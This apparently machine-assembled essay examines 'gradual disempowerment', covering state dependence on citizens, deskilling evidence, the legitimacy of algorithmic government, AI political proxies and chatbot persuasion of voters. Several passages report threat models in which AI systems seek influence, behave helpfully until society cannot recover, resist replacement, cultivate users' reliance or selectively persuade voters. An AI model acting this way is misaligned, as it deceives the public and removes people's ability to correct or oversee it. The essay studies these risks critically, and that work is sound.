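The theory of gradual disempowerment, from Kulveit and colleagues, starts with why governments serve their people. Elections are the visible reason, but states also cannot function without people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom they cite, argued that this reliance pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive. Governments have a reason to build schools when they need skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they need willing soldiers. Even a dictator depends on guards who can refuse orders.

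Their next premise is that AI reduces each of these needs. If AI does most of the work in an economy, most tax revenue will come from AI profits, and the government will have less reason to invest in people's skills. If AI runs surveillance and weapons, there will be fewer soldiers and police who could refuse an order, and protests will be easier to predict and stop. If AI drafts and interprets the law, fewer decisions will pass through officials who can use their discretion.

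Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending, and a wave of strikes cuts the money from those taxes by a tenth. The government loses 8 per cent of its revenue and has to negotiate. If those taxes made up only 10 per cent of its revenue, the same strikes would cost it 1 per cent.

Governments would still have good reasons to adopt the systems, so the outcome can come about without anyone planning it. Rival states may be using the systems, which also process information faster and more cheaply than officials do and don't take bribes or build up a power base of their own.

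Democracy could continue in form, with people voting, parliaments sitting and oversight boards meeting. But the boards might need more AI to review the AI's decisions, and the government would face few consequences for ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment" and accept that it could bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. In their worst case, "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer understand the laws they live under and struggle to keep basic freedoms.

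The premise that governments will need people less is a forecast. By the paper's own figures, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, so governments still depend heavily on people who work. It is also unclear how much influence people would keep if they had only their votes. Retired people do little paid work, yet parties court them because they turn out at elections, which is evidence that votes alone give people influence. But retired people live among workers whose taxes the state needs, so their influence may not come from votes alone.

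Taxing AI and paying everyone an income could make up for lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would protect people from poverty but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their money.

### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it gets most of its income from sources such as oil and has little need to tax its citizens. People who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI revenue to have a similar effect.

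*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, repeats the comparison and argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it obscures the more worrying possibility that a government can keep its citizens comfortable and still give them little say.

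Oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Countries with strong institutions may therefore cope better with AI revenue than the comparison suggests. But every oil state has needed human soldiers, police and officials. A state that could also replace them with AI would depend on its people less than any existing rentier state does.

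### How one office becomes dependent

A government that fully intends to serve its voters could still lose the ability to govern without AI. An invented benefits office shows how.

The office decides 60,000 claims a year. A claim takes two hours by hand, and each caseworker has 1,500 hours a year for casework, so the office needs 80 caseworkers. It then buys an AI system that drafts every decision. It keeps 20 caseworkers to review the drafts, which gives them 30 minutes per claim, and the government spends the other 60 salaries elsewhere.

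Nobody can redo a two-hour decision in 30 minutes, so the reviewers mostly check that a draft looks reasonable. Of the original 20 staff, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements have only ever reviewed drafts. About 12 people in the office can still decide a claim by hand after five years, and about 7 can after ten.

Suppose a court orders the office to switch the system off. An experienced caseworker can train three people a year, but this takes half her time. The table is based on the assumptions that trainees decide no claims until they finish and that nobody else leaves in the meantime.

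| When the system goes off | People who can decide a claim by hand | Years until the office has 80 such people | Claims waiting by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the job cuts | 20 | 1 | 52,500 |
| Five years later | 12 | 2 | 83,600 |
| Ten years later | 7 | 2 | 103,100 |

Eighty caseworkers can only keep up with new claims, so the backlog remains until the office hires even more people. The office could avoid the backlog by keeping the system running while it trained staff, but not if the system was unlawful or broken. Either way, the government has to find the money for 60 salaries, which it has been spending on something else.

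The rules may also become more complicated, because once software applies them, lawmakers can add exceptions without paying for more staff. If a claim then takes three hours to process by hand, the office needs 120 caseworkers to replace the system.

Keeping the ability to check the system is much cheaper. Two caseworkers could decide 1,500 randomly chosen claims a year from scratch and compare their decisions with the system's. If 5 per cent of the system's decisions were wrong, they could estimate its error rate at between about 4 and 6 per cent. The work would also keep both caseworkers in practice.

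### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

The office's 30-minute reviews are useful only if reviewers notice bad drafts, and automation bias makes this less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the software's design and how accountable people are for the result.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets at West Point with members of the public on an identification task in which an AI system gave advice. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, 8.3 per cent of the cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public followed it, after adjustment for their background in AI, beliefs about it and practice scores.

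If 5 per cent of the benefits office's drafts are wrong, 3,000 wrong drafts reach the reviewers each year. The reviewers would approve about 250 at the cadets' rate and about 550 at the public's. The true number would probably be higher, because those rates come from easy questions and benefits claims can be hard. A caseworker in this office also reviews 3,000 drafts a year, and by her ten-thousandth, in her fourth year, she may be less alert than cadets or members of the public taking part in an experiment.

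### Do people lose the skill?

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the quality of people's unaided decisions after they have used an algorithm for some time, minus the quality those decisions would have had if they had never used it. A negative value means that using the algorithm has made people worse at deciding without it. If researchers could measure the effect, they would know whether this happens. The paper calls the evidence for such losses "nascent".

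In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some participants to solve fraction problems with GPT-5, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for a control group that had worked alone.

That gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weaker participants with GPT-5 could use its answers to avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap was smaller. Participants who had been given the AI solved 71 per cent of the problems, against 77 per cent for the others. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But participants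 chose how to use the AI, so their choice may not have caused this difference.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong. The results show that people missed out on practice and made less effort, but not that anyone lost a skill built up over years. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the effect depends on how people use AI. It notes that assistants that withhold answers can prevent the loss, but have not yet left people better off than if they had worked without AI.

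The most discussed evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 doctors in Poland whose hospitals introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the hospitals introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without the AI.

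Something other than lost skill may explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no evidence that using AI made doctors less skilled. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before and 27.2 per cent after. There were so few procedures that the data are also consistent with a true fall to about 23 per cent.

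The experienced doctors had also done no better with the AI, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of procedures with AI, up from 31.9 per cent before. After the AI was removed, they did about as well as they had at the start, adjusting for differences between patients, so they had neither become dependent on it nor learned from it.

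An office can lose a skill even if no individual does. In the benefits office, people who know how to decide a claim leave, and their replacements never learn. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Studies of doctors who already know their job cannot detect either process.

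### The steps that rest on theory

Other steps towards dependence have only theoretical support so far. For example, agencies might cut jobs because AI saves staff time, and then be unable to afford to go back. The table above shows what would follow, using invented numbers.

Delegation may also be hard to reverse because decisions become too complex for people to check. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey that hints at this. The share of participants who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0 to 65.2 per cent. In the last wave, their confidence in solving complex problems alone was 63.6 per cent, and their confidence in checking the AI's solutions was slightly lower, at 59.1 per cent. The confidence figures are self-assessments, though, and people who doubt their ability to check an answer may still do it well.

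An office could plausibly come to rely on a supplier because its records are in the supplier's format, other software connects to the supplier's product, and the staff know no other. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar idea, in which a user can come to rely on an AI adviser more or less over time. The adviser can give the best answer now or cultivate the user's reliance, which will give it more influence later. The model resembles those of markets where changing suppliers is expensive, so a firm attracts customers with a good offer and profits once they are unlikely to leave. It shows what an adviser that seeks influence could gain, but is not evidence that any real system or supplier behaves this way.

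### When nothing looks wrong

An office may also find no reason in its own figures to take decisions back from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in *What failure looks like* (2019), arguing that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether he should, because there is no quick way to measure whether it has succeeded.

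Suppose the benefits office judges its system by the number of appeals. A system that learns from this number might word its refusals so that people give up, including people with valid claims. Appeals would fall, and the managers would think the system had improved. They could correct the measure once they noticed the problem, but Christiano expects that as systems grow more complex, people will need AI to make the corrections too, and that this AI will pursue something else that is easy to measure.

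In the second half of the essay, some systems seek influence for themselves. They behave helpfully until society could no longer recover from their failure. Leaders might then give an order and find that the institution ignores it. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared the systems to 100 billion employees. People would have nobody else to do the work, the employees could stop any attempt to replace them, and nearly everyone who did anything in the world would oppose going back.

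*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds another mechanism, policy myopia, which is the habit of dealing with visible crises before slow, hidden risks. Each crisis takes money and experts away from prevention, until the institution has nobody left who could spot the next problem early. In the benefits office, the two caseworkers who recheck a random sample are the obvious people to move when a backlog gets into the news. The system works as well as before, but without their checks the office would not notice if it got worse.

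In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have ways to contest decisions. These time spans follow from the equations he chose and are not forecasts. The mechanism is believable because governments neglected prevention long before AI, but the claim that the damage would be permanent has much less support.

### Can governments take decisions back?

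Critics of these theories can fairly point out that governments have already abandoned harmful automation, including Robodebt. But Robodebt sent people bills they could dispute, and its flaw can be explained in one sentence. Another system might decide most claims slightly better than the old office did, but a few very badly and for reasons nobody could trace. That system might never cause such a scandal, and if it did, the government might buy a better system instead of returning the decisions to people.

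Competition between suppliers gives some protection. An office that can change suppliers can demand lower prices and better service, and it can run two systems on the same claims. If each is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 5,700 of the 60,000 claims. Eight caseworkers could decide those by hand, leaving about 150 claims that both systems got wrong. Systems trained on similar data would probably share many more mistakes. An office that can leave any one supplier may also still need at least one of them. To judge whether a new system is better than the old one, it needs people who can recognise a good decision.

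AI might also help citizens supervise the state. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that many problems of oversight would go away if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. Such an assistant could read every regulation and tell a claimant if her claim seemed to have been wrongly refused. This would address the worry about complexity quite well if the government published its records and citizens' systems were nearly as capable as its own. It would help less with leverage, because voters who know what their government is doing still need a way to stop it.

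The same notes argue that people with formal power over the state will keep it as long as AI systems do what their users want. On this view, ordinary citizens might lose influence, but presidents and company heads would not, because truthful AI advisers would warn them in time. Formal authority hasn't always preserved real power. The British king still assents to every law but has no real say in any of them. However, it took a civil war, an execution and a deposition to reduce the monarchy's power, which is some evidence that rulers resist when they can see their authority going.

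A more basic objection in the notes is that handing decisions to AI may be good, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. If a system is more competent and better motivated than officials, few people would want to go back. But the office would have to confirm that its system was better, and keep confirming it as the system changed, so it would still face the problem of checking. People's values change too. Sahoo warns that a system built around the values of 2026 might still be applying them in 2050, when the people who could have argued for an update were long gone.

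The notes also recommend leaving most of this work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to solve it with. AI tutors, for instance, might train far more than three new caseworkers at a time. Waiting does little harm as long as somebody is measuring what the institution can still do without AI. In the benefits office, a five-year delay adds about 31,000 claims to the eventual backlog. In any of those years, two caseworkers who decide a sample of claims by hand could warn managers that the system was getting worse.

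## Could decisions made by AI be legitimate?

Suppose the two caseworkers who recheck the benefits office's claims find that its AI system makes fewer mistakes than the old staff did. The office would have good reason to keep the system, but a claimant could still ask what gives anyone the right to decide her claim this way. Accuracy isn't enough to establish that right, since a stranger who broke into the office and decided every claim correctly would have no right to do so.

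Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with fairness, accuracy, expertise or public acceptance. They think a theory of legitimacy must explain how some people can hold power over others when all are free and equal. They apply this test to the people who design, buy and use a system. They think it comes before any debate about fairness, because discussing how someone should use a power fairly assumes that they should have it.

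### Danaher's argument

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that government by algorithm endangers legitimacy. He calls a government an algocracy if algorithms organise the information behind its decisions and so limit what people can do within it. This can be true even if no machine has seized power and officials still sign everything. Danaher leaves privacy aside and focuses on opacity, meaning that people cannot follow the reasons for a decision.

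His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where software assigns each new item to wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He fears that citizens will accept one useful system after another and end up in a similar position towards their government.

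Anyone who judges procedures only by their results will reject the premise that people must take part in them and understand them. Danaher thinks both results and procedures matter. He points out that if only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate.

A more difficult objection is that ordinary government also fails a strict version of this test. Few people can follow their country's tax law, and hardly anyone takes part in writing it. Danaher replies that our present reliance on experts is a compromise, and that we should probably overcome it if we could. But if today's democracies are legitimate despite this compromise, a government can be legitimate without its citizens fully understanding its decisions, and the dispute is over how much they must understand. Danaher's own standard is moderate. Taxpayers must be able to examine and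 challenge the factors an algorithm uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it does so, but they don't need to follow every calculation.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. For example, an official who hides her reasons may be escaping her duty to answer for them. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so standards designed for human rulers may apply less strongly to them. The paper concludes that critics need a new basis for calling algocracy illegitimate. Critics could reply that the people who deploy an algorithm still have duties, and can't escape them by handing the work to software. That reply fits the benefits office well, but it would be weaker against a system that no person could control.

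Only some algorithms make it harder for people to understand decisions and take part in them. Anyone could have followed Robodebt's division by 26, though the procedure was still unlawful. Danaher accepts that governments could in principle use systems people can follow, but he expects this to be difficult. Companies protect their software as a trade secret, and agencies keep theirs secret to prevent cheating. Machine learning produces rules that even the programmers often can't explain. Each new program also usually works together with many older ones, so a person might understand one of them and still not know where the result came from.

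Even if both premises are true, it follows only that algorithms threaten legitimacy. Danaher treats the loss of understanding as a drawback, which a large enough benefit could outweigh.

### Resistance and accommodation

One response is to resist such systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this would work everywhere, because the technology is spreading and becoming harder to notice. He also doubts that it would be right. For example, algorithms may help an understaffed tax office catch more evaders, which brings in money for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher takes this possibility seriously but doesn't endorse it, because programmers can build the same bias into the software.

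The alternative, which Danaher calls accommodation, is to keep the algorithms and find ways for people to stay involved. The most familiar way is human review. But nobody can review reasoning that is beyond human understanding, and if the reasoning is merely difficult, only specialists can review it. Citizens and judges would then have to trust the specialists, so rule by experts would replace rule by algorithm.

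Danaher's other proposals try to strengthen citizens directly. Drugs or implants might improve people's thinking, though probably not enough for them to follow a system that sifts billions of records. Citizens could record what officials do, but recordings wouldn't explain how an algorithm reaches its decisions. Or everyone could have an AI assistant to interpret the government's systems. Here Danaher mentions the teams of humans and computers that were then playing the best chess. Top players could handicap these teams by second-guessing the computer too often. If that is typical, people who understand less may get better results from their assistants.

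Danaher thinks the best hope is to combine a legal right to human review with some way of making ordinary people better able to use it. He isn't confident that such a way will be found in time.

### The case for better decisions

Danaher modelled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's work on "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund sets out the case for epistocracy to answer it. The case is that some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them, and that some people are better at recognising which these are. On this view, a procedure is more likely to reach good decisions, and so to be legitimate, if those people have most of the authority, so they should have it. Replacing "those people" with "an AI system" gives the argument from expertise for algocracy.

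Estlund replies that knowing more than others does not give someone the right to rule them. As Danaher presents his view, those who hold power must be able to justify it with reasons that the people under it can understand and could accept. People may also reasonably distrust a group that claims to know best. If a transport economist understands bus contracts better than anyone on the town council, the council has good reason to consult her, but her knowledge doesn't entitle her to sign the contract. On the ladder of delegation, expertise supports an advisory role but gives little support for deciding alone.

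In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman asks whether this reply would still hold if the expert were much better. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Some philosophers value democracy only for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. Lechterman argues that if an algocrat reliably did better on all of these, those philosophers would have to regard handing it power as a moral duty.

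Other philosophers value democracy because it treats people as equals, whereas a king or an aristocracy ranks some above others. Lechterman doubts that this rules out the algocrat, because it would not live among people or enjoy social privileges, so people would still be equal to one another. That seems right only if no person owns or adjusts the algocrat. If a company could change its instructions, the company's managers would rank above everyone else.

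Lechterman ends by defending the value of self-government, arguing that even good laws would leave people alienated if the laws did not come from their own decisions. He admits that it is unclear how much this matters, and that many people might give up self-government for a large reduction in injustice.

The argument from expertise also depends on there being a right answer. Suppose a council must choose between two bus companies, one whose bid is 5 per cent cheaper and another that would keep 40 local drivers in work. A good system could forecast both effects accurately, but its forecasts wouldn't show which matters more. The council makes the political choice itself if it decides how much weight to give each effect, and the system's skill at forecasting doesn't qualify it to make that choice instead. The argument for delegating to an expert system is therefore strongest where people already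 agree on the goal.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, the philosopher Seth Lazar holds that power is justified only if it is used for the right purpose, in the right way and by the right people. Better decisions help meet the first condition but do less for the other two, which AI may meet less well than human experts. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a chapter in which Bertsou and colleagues note that experts and AI both promise efficient, evidence-based decisions, but that AI can make decisions harder to question and accountability less clear.

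### Can a parliament authorise what it cannot understand?

An elected parliament could put the right people in charge by passing a law. In the 2025 version of their paper, Stone and Mittelstadt consider this more promising than individual consent. Someone who needs benefits can't refuse the system that awards them, and if the system is opaque, she doesn't know what she is agreeing to.

Members of parliament often vote on things they don't fully understand. They can set up a central bank without mastering its economic models, or a medicines regulator without knowing much chemistry. Their lack of technical knowledge alone can't make such a law invalid. But the members do know what the bank is for, who runs it and how to change its powers.

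Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* (2025) lists five things a government could justify when it uses an algorithm: the decision in a particular case, the rule that produced it, the goal the designers set, how well the system meets that goal, and its effects on society. Most technical methods of explaining AI deal with the individual decision and the rule. Pamuk argues that the public needs a justification of the goal, the performance and the effects, because these involve political choices for which it can hold someone responsible.

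For example, the benefits office could run its system on either of two settings. The strict setting refuses 2,000 valid claims a year and pays 500 invalid ones. The generous setting refuses 500 valid claims and pays 2,000 invalid ones. Each makes 2,500 mistakes in 60,000 claims, so both are about 96 per cent accurate. A member of parliament who hears only that figure can't tell the settings apart, but with the four error counts she can choose between them without knowing anything about machine learning.

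Pamuk warns that other kinds of explanation can weaken the public. For example, an agency might tell people what they would have to change to get a different decision. If a child-protection agency told parents to move house or get medical treatment to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey, without knowing whether the advice made sense. If an agency published the technical details, ordinary people would need experts to interpret them. Those experts often come from the companies that build the systems, and voters can't hold them accountable.

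A parliament's approval may also fail to cover everyone who gains power. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a program that American judges used to help decide whom to detain before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. A law that lets judges detain people doesn't obviously give a software company a share of that power, so the company's share needs its own justification. Approval can also go out of date. If the benefits office's supplier switched from the generous setting to the strict one after the vote, the policy in force would no longer be the one parliament approved.

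Parliament might not avoid these problems by approving in advance whatever the system decides. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation among people who are roughly equal. If they came to regard a system as superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to reject its judgement, and their approval would no longer be conditional. Dependence could have the same effect, because a parliament without the staff to do the work itself would have little choice but to keep using the system, even if it had the formal authority to repeal the law.

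Existing law is poorly suited to decisions made by AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that the standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court still assume a human official. Albania's Constitutional Court kept to that assumption when it said that technology cannot transfer public powers.

### Does a vote count if AI won it?

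Voters could also approve the handover themselves. Suppose the town holds a referendum on letting an AI system award its contracts. The company that built the system offers a chatbot to discuss the proposal with anyone interested, and the proposal passes by 52,000 votes to 48,000. If the council followed the rules, the result may well be legally valid. But whether the voters have really authorised the system depends partly on what the chatbot told them.

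Suppose the AI gave accurate arguments and answered questions about the risks honestly. The vote should then count as much as if people had heard the same arguments from a newspaper. The company stands to gain, but so does every candidate who asks for votes. A subtler worry is that a long list of claims may impress people who haven't weighed any of them, which the persuasion experiments couldn't rule out. But elections have never required voters to have good reasons, and few governments would be legitimate if they did.

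Now suppose that everything the chatbot said was true, but it chose its facts to suit each listener. It told taxpayers about savings and shopkeepers about bribery, and never mentioned that the company could change the criteria for awards without asking the council. Ordinary campaigns select their facts too, but their opponents can point out what a speech or leaflet leaves out. They can't do this for thousands of private conversations.

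It also matters what the chatbot left out. If it exaggerated the savings by omitting some costs, people approved the system for poor reasons, but they still approved the system they got. If it hid the company's control over the criteria, people thought they were only giving the council a tool and didn't know they were giving the company power. Although everything the chatbot said was true, the second case is much closer to no consent at all.

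In the last case the chatbot said something false, for instance that the council could switch the system off at any time, when the contract ran for ten years. If 3,000 yes voters would otherwise have voted no, the proposal would have lost by 49,000 to 51,000, so it won only because of the falsehood. If only 1,000 would have, it would still have passed, by 51,000 to 49,000, and one could argue that the town authorised the system. But the 48,000 who voted no never agreed to it. A fair contest gives them reason to accept defeat, and deception weakens that reason whether or not it changes the result.

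In practice nobody could count the deceived voters, because participants in the experiments rarely noticed false claims, and voters who don't know they were misled can't report it. The company may not have intended to deceive anyone, since chatbots produce more false claims when they supply a lot of facts. Its intentions affect how much it is to blame but matter less for consent, because the voters were equally mistaken about what they were approving.

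Human politicians also mislead voters, but people don't usually conclude that the resulting government is illegitimate, partly because voters who discover the truth can vote that government out at the next election. This protection is weaker if the system that gained power also advises voters on whether to keep it, because it could persuade them again at each new vote. Human incumbents have advantages too, but their opponents can usually reach the same voters by similar means. For a vote on AI to be comparable, the town would need at least a record of the chatbot's messages, an equally capable chatbot for the other side, and a real chance to reverse the decision later.

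### AI proxies and augmented democracy

Some proposals would keep citizens in charge by giving each one an AI to act for them. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo suggested a personal bot for every citizen, trained on information the person provides. The bots would negotiate with one another over legislation and could reduce politicians' role or replace them. Lechterman groups this idea with AI candidates under the name "augmented electoral democracy".

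*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a gradual route to something similar. An AI assistant would first advise its user how to vote. Later it might vote for her when her opinion was clear and ask her when it wasn't. Eventually, millions of these proxies could debate and amend laws in a huge legislature. A popular idea can now fail in a referendum because the proposal is badly worded, and its supporters may wait years to try again. Proxies could keep revising the text. They could also give more influence to people who rarely have time to vote, if everyone had equal access to a proxy.

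A proxy would sometimes misjudge its user's views. If it voted on 300 questions a year and guessed her view correctly on 95 per cent of them, it would cast 15 votes she disagreed with. The essay suggests that proxies should check their guesses with their users. If she reviewed 20 votes chosen at random, she would find one mistake on average, which would give her a rough idea of how far to trust the proxy.

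But she can only mark the proxy's answers if she already has opinions on those 20 questions. The essay's most basic concern about proxies is that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, and may not have any until they have done some of this. Lechterman makes the same objection to Hidalgo's proposal. A proxy that explains an issue and then asks for its user's view may help create the opinion it goes on to represent. If she accepts its account of what she thinks, the proxy has in effect persuaded her and then voted with her authority.

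Danaher objects that few citizens could build their own proxies, so they would depend on experts again. The experts who design the proxies would decide how a proxy interprets vague wishes, which compromises it accepts and when it asks its user for instructions. Elected representatives make much the same decisions for their constituents, so the designers would become new, unelected representatives.

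Defenders of AI proxies can answer that users could correct or replace their proxy at any time, whereas voters may have to wait years to replace a member of parliament. This is an advantage if users can tell when their proxy has misrepresented them and if the available proxies differ. Switching may achieve little if most proxies run on the same model.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* proposes using AI to summarise what a community seems to want, to help people discover their own views. It opposes making the summary binding, because that would take the decision away from the people the summary is supposed to represent. AI proxies that only gave advice would avoid most of the objections, but they would also lose their main attraction, which is sparing people from attending to hundreds of votes themselves.

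### What people say they would accept

Surveys measure descriptive legitimacy, meaning what people believe about a government's right to rule. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of seats held by members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Lechterman reports that 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians in this way. Support was 31 per cent in Britain, 40 per cent in the United States and over 75 per cent in China.

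These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The survey was done before ChatGPT came out, when few people had talked with a capable AI system. Giving an AI a few seats is also very different from giving it a majority, and some respondents may have used the question to complain about politicians.

The percentages also don't show why people favour or oppose the idea. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to the reasons for and against delegation. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three short descriptions, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Each description, chosen at random, covered either how people do the work now or the benefits of letting AI do routine parts of it. Some of the AI versions added a warning that the government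 would become dependent on the system, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

The researchers measured trust by asking whether people could trust the government to act in citizens' interests and to make quick, good decisions. They measured loss of control by asking whether people agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect their lives.

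When participants read only about the benefits of AI, their average trust in the government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. Their sense of losing control over it also rose, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A single question about whether they supported AI in government would not have shown both changes.

The warnings had larger effects. Participants' average rating for loss of control was 4.14 when people did the work, 5.36 with the warning about challenging decisions, and 5.43 with either of the other warnings. Trust was lower than in the human version, even though participants who read a warning had also read about the benefits. Depending on the warning, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of them wanted the state to use less AI.

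The experiment doesn't show how much of this reaction was to AI, because the human version described the current procedure without a matching warning, for example that officials are overworked or that appeals take a year. Such a warning might also have reduced trust and made people feel less in control.

None of these answers can establish a right to rule. The citizens in "Franchise" are proud of an election in which nobody votes. Stone and Mittelstadt give a reason to expect such mistakes: people become less willing to question an institution as it becomes part of their daily lives. Automated systems also seem objective, and companies often don't disclose how these systems work. Objections can be mistaken too, since people who feel they have lost control may not have had much before.

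Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy if people did not recognise its authority. He compares this situation with social media, which let far more people speak in public but still angered people because a few companies set the rules. He argues that governments without such recognition can expect resistance and find it harder to make lasting policy.

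Stone and Mittelstadt's point about habit suggests that people will accept AI in government more readily as they get used to it. Wuttke and colleagues expect the opposite, a "failure by success" in which early benefits encourage wider use until people notice what they have given up. Their experiment can't show which will happen, because participants learned about the benefits and the risks within minutes. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people for years while those people's tax or benefits office handed its work to AI.

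## Who gains power if AI persuades voters and advises governments?

The company that develops a widely used assistant is in the best position to gain power, because the same product can inform millions of voters and advise the officials they elect. A governing party could gain even more if AI also replaced the officials and soldiers who might refuse the party's orders. A wealthy campaign has less to gain, since its opponents can buy the same tools. The AI system itself would gain power only if it had aims of its own and people failed to notice or stop it.

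### A campaign with more money

To win by persuasion, a wealthy campaign would need much better chatbots than its opponents, or many more conversations with voters. Money helps with both, but rivals can hire the same vendors, most people ignore campaign texts, and the effect of a conversation fades. A winning candidate still has to govern through officials and software that the campaign doesn't control.

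Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, worried about unequal persuasion tools when chatbots were still poor at conversation. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI could become powerful at persuasion before it matched people at most other tasks. He reasoned that persuasion doesn't require general intelligence and that language models were improving faster than most other areas of AI. A program could also learn from millions of conversations, while past propagandists had to rely on slow, unreliable signs of what worked.

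He thought the balance between ideologies might not change if they all had equally good tools. But he expected larger movements to have better ones, because they have more money and data and the tools improve with use. The likely result would be fewer and stronger ideologies, which would also use the tools to keep their own members loyal. The public would then reason less well together and find it harder to notice other dangers, including those from AI.

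Kokotajlo called all of this speculative and expected gradual progress. He gave a 5 per cent chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment. Chatbots have since out-argued expert debaters in text, which supports his main forecast. His point about learning has held up less well in elections, because a campaign never finds out how a particular person voted.

He also thought it possible but unlikely that the truth would win if every side had equally good software for making arguments. Hackenburg's experiments give some support to that doubt. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so equally good software would give the truth no obvious advantage.

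### Why a common slant doesn't cancel out

Voters can tell which side a campaign's chatbot supports, and the other side can deploy its own. A general assistant such as ChatGPT has users from every party, who often want information and have less reason to be wary. If its answers slightly favour one party, they push all those users in the same direction, including between elections.

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A million people vote, and parties A and B start level. Each party's chatbot talks with 50,000 people and persuades 2,000 of them (4 per cent) to switch from the other party. Meanwhile, 300,000 voters use a single AI assistant, whose slant raises party A's share of their votes by one percentage point.

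| Stage | People who change sides | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any persuasion | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| After both campaigns | 2,000 in each direction | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| After the assistant's slant | 3,000 from B to A | 503,000 | 497,000 |

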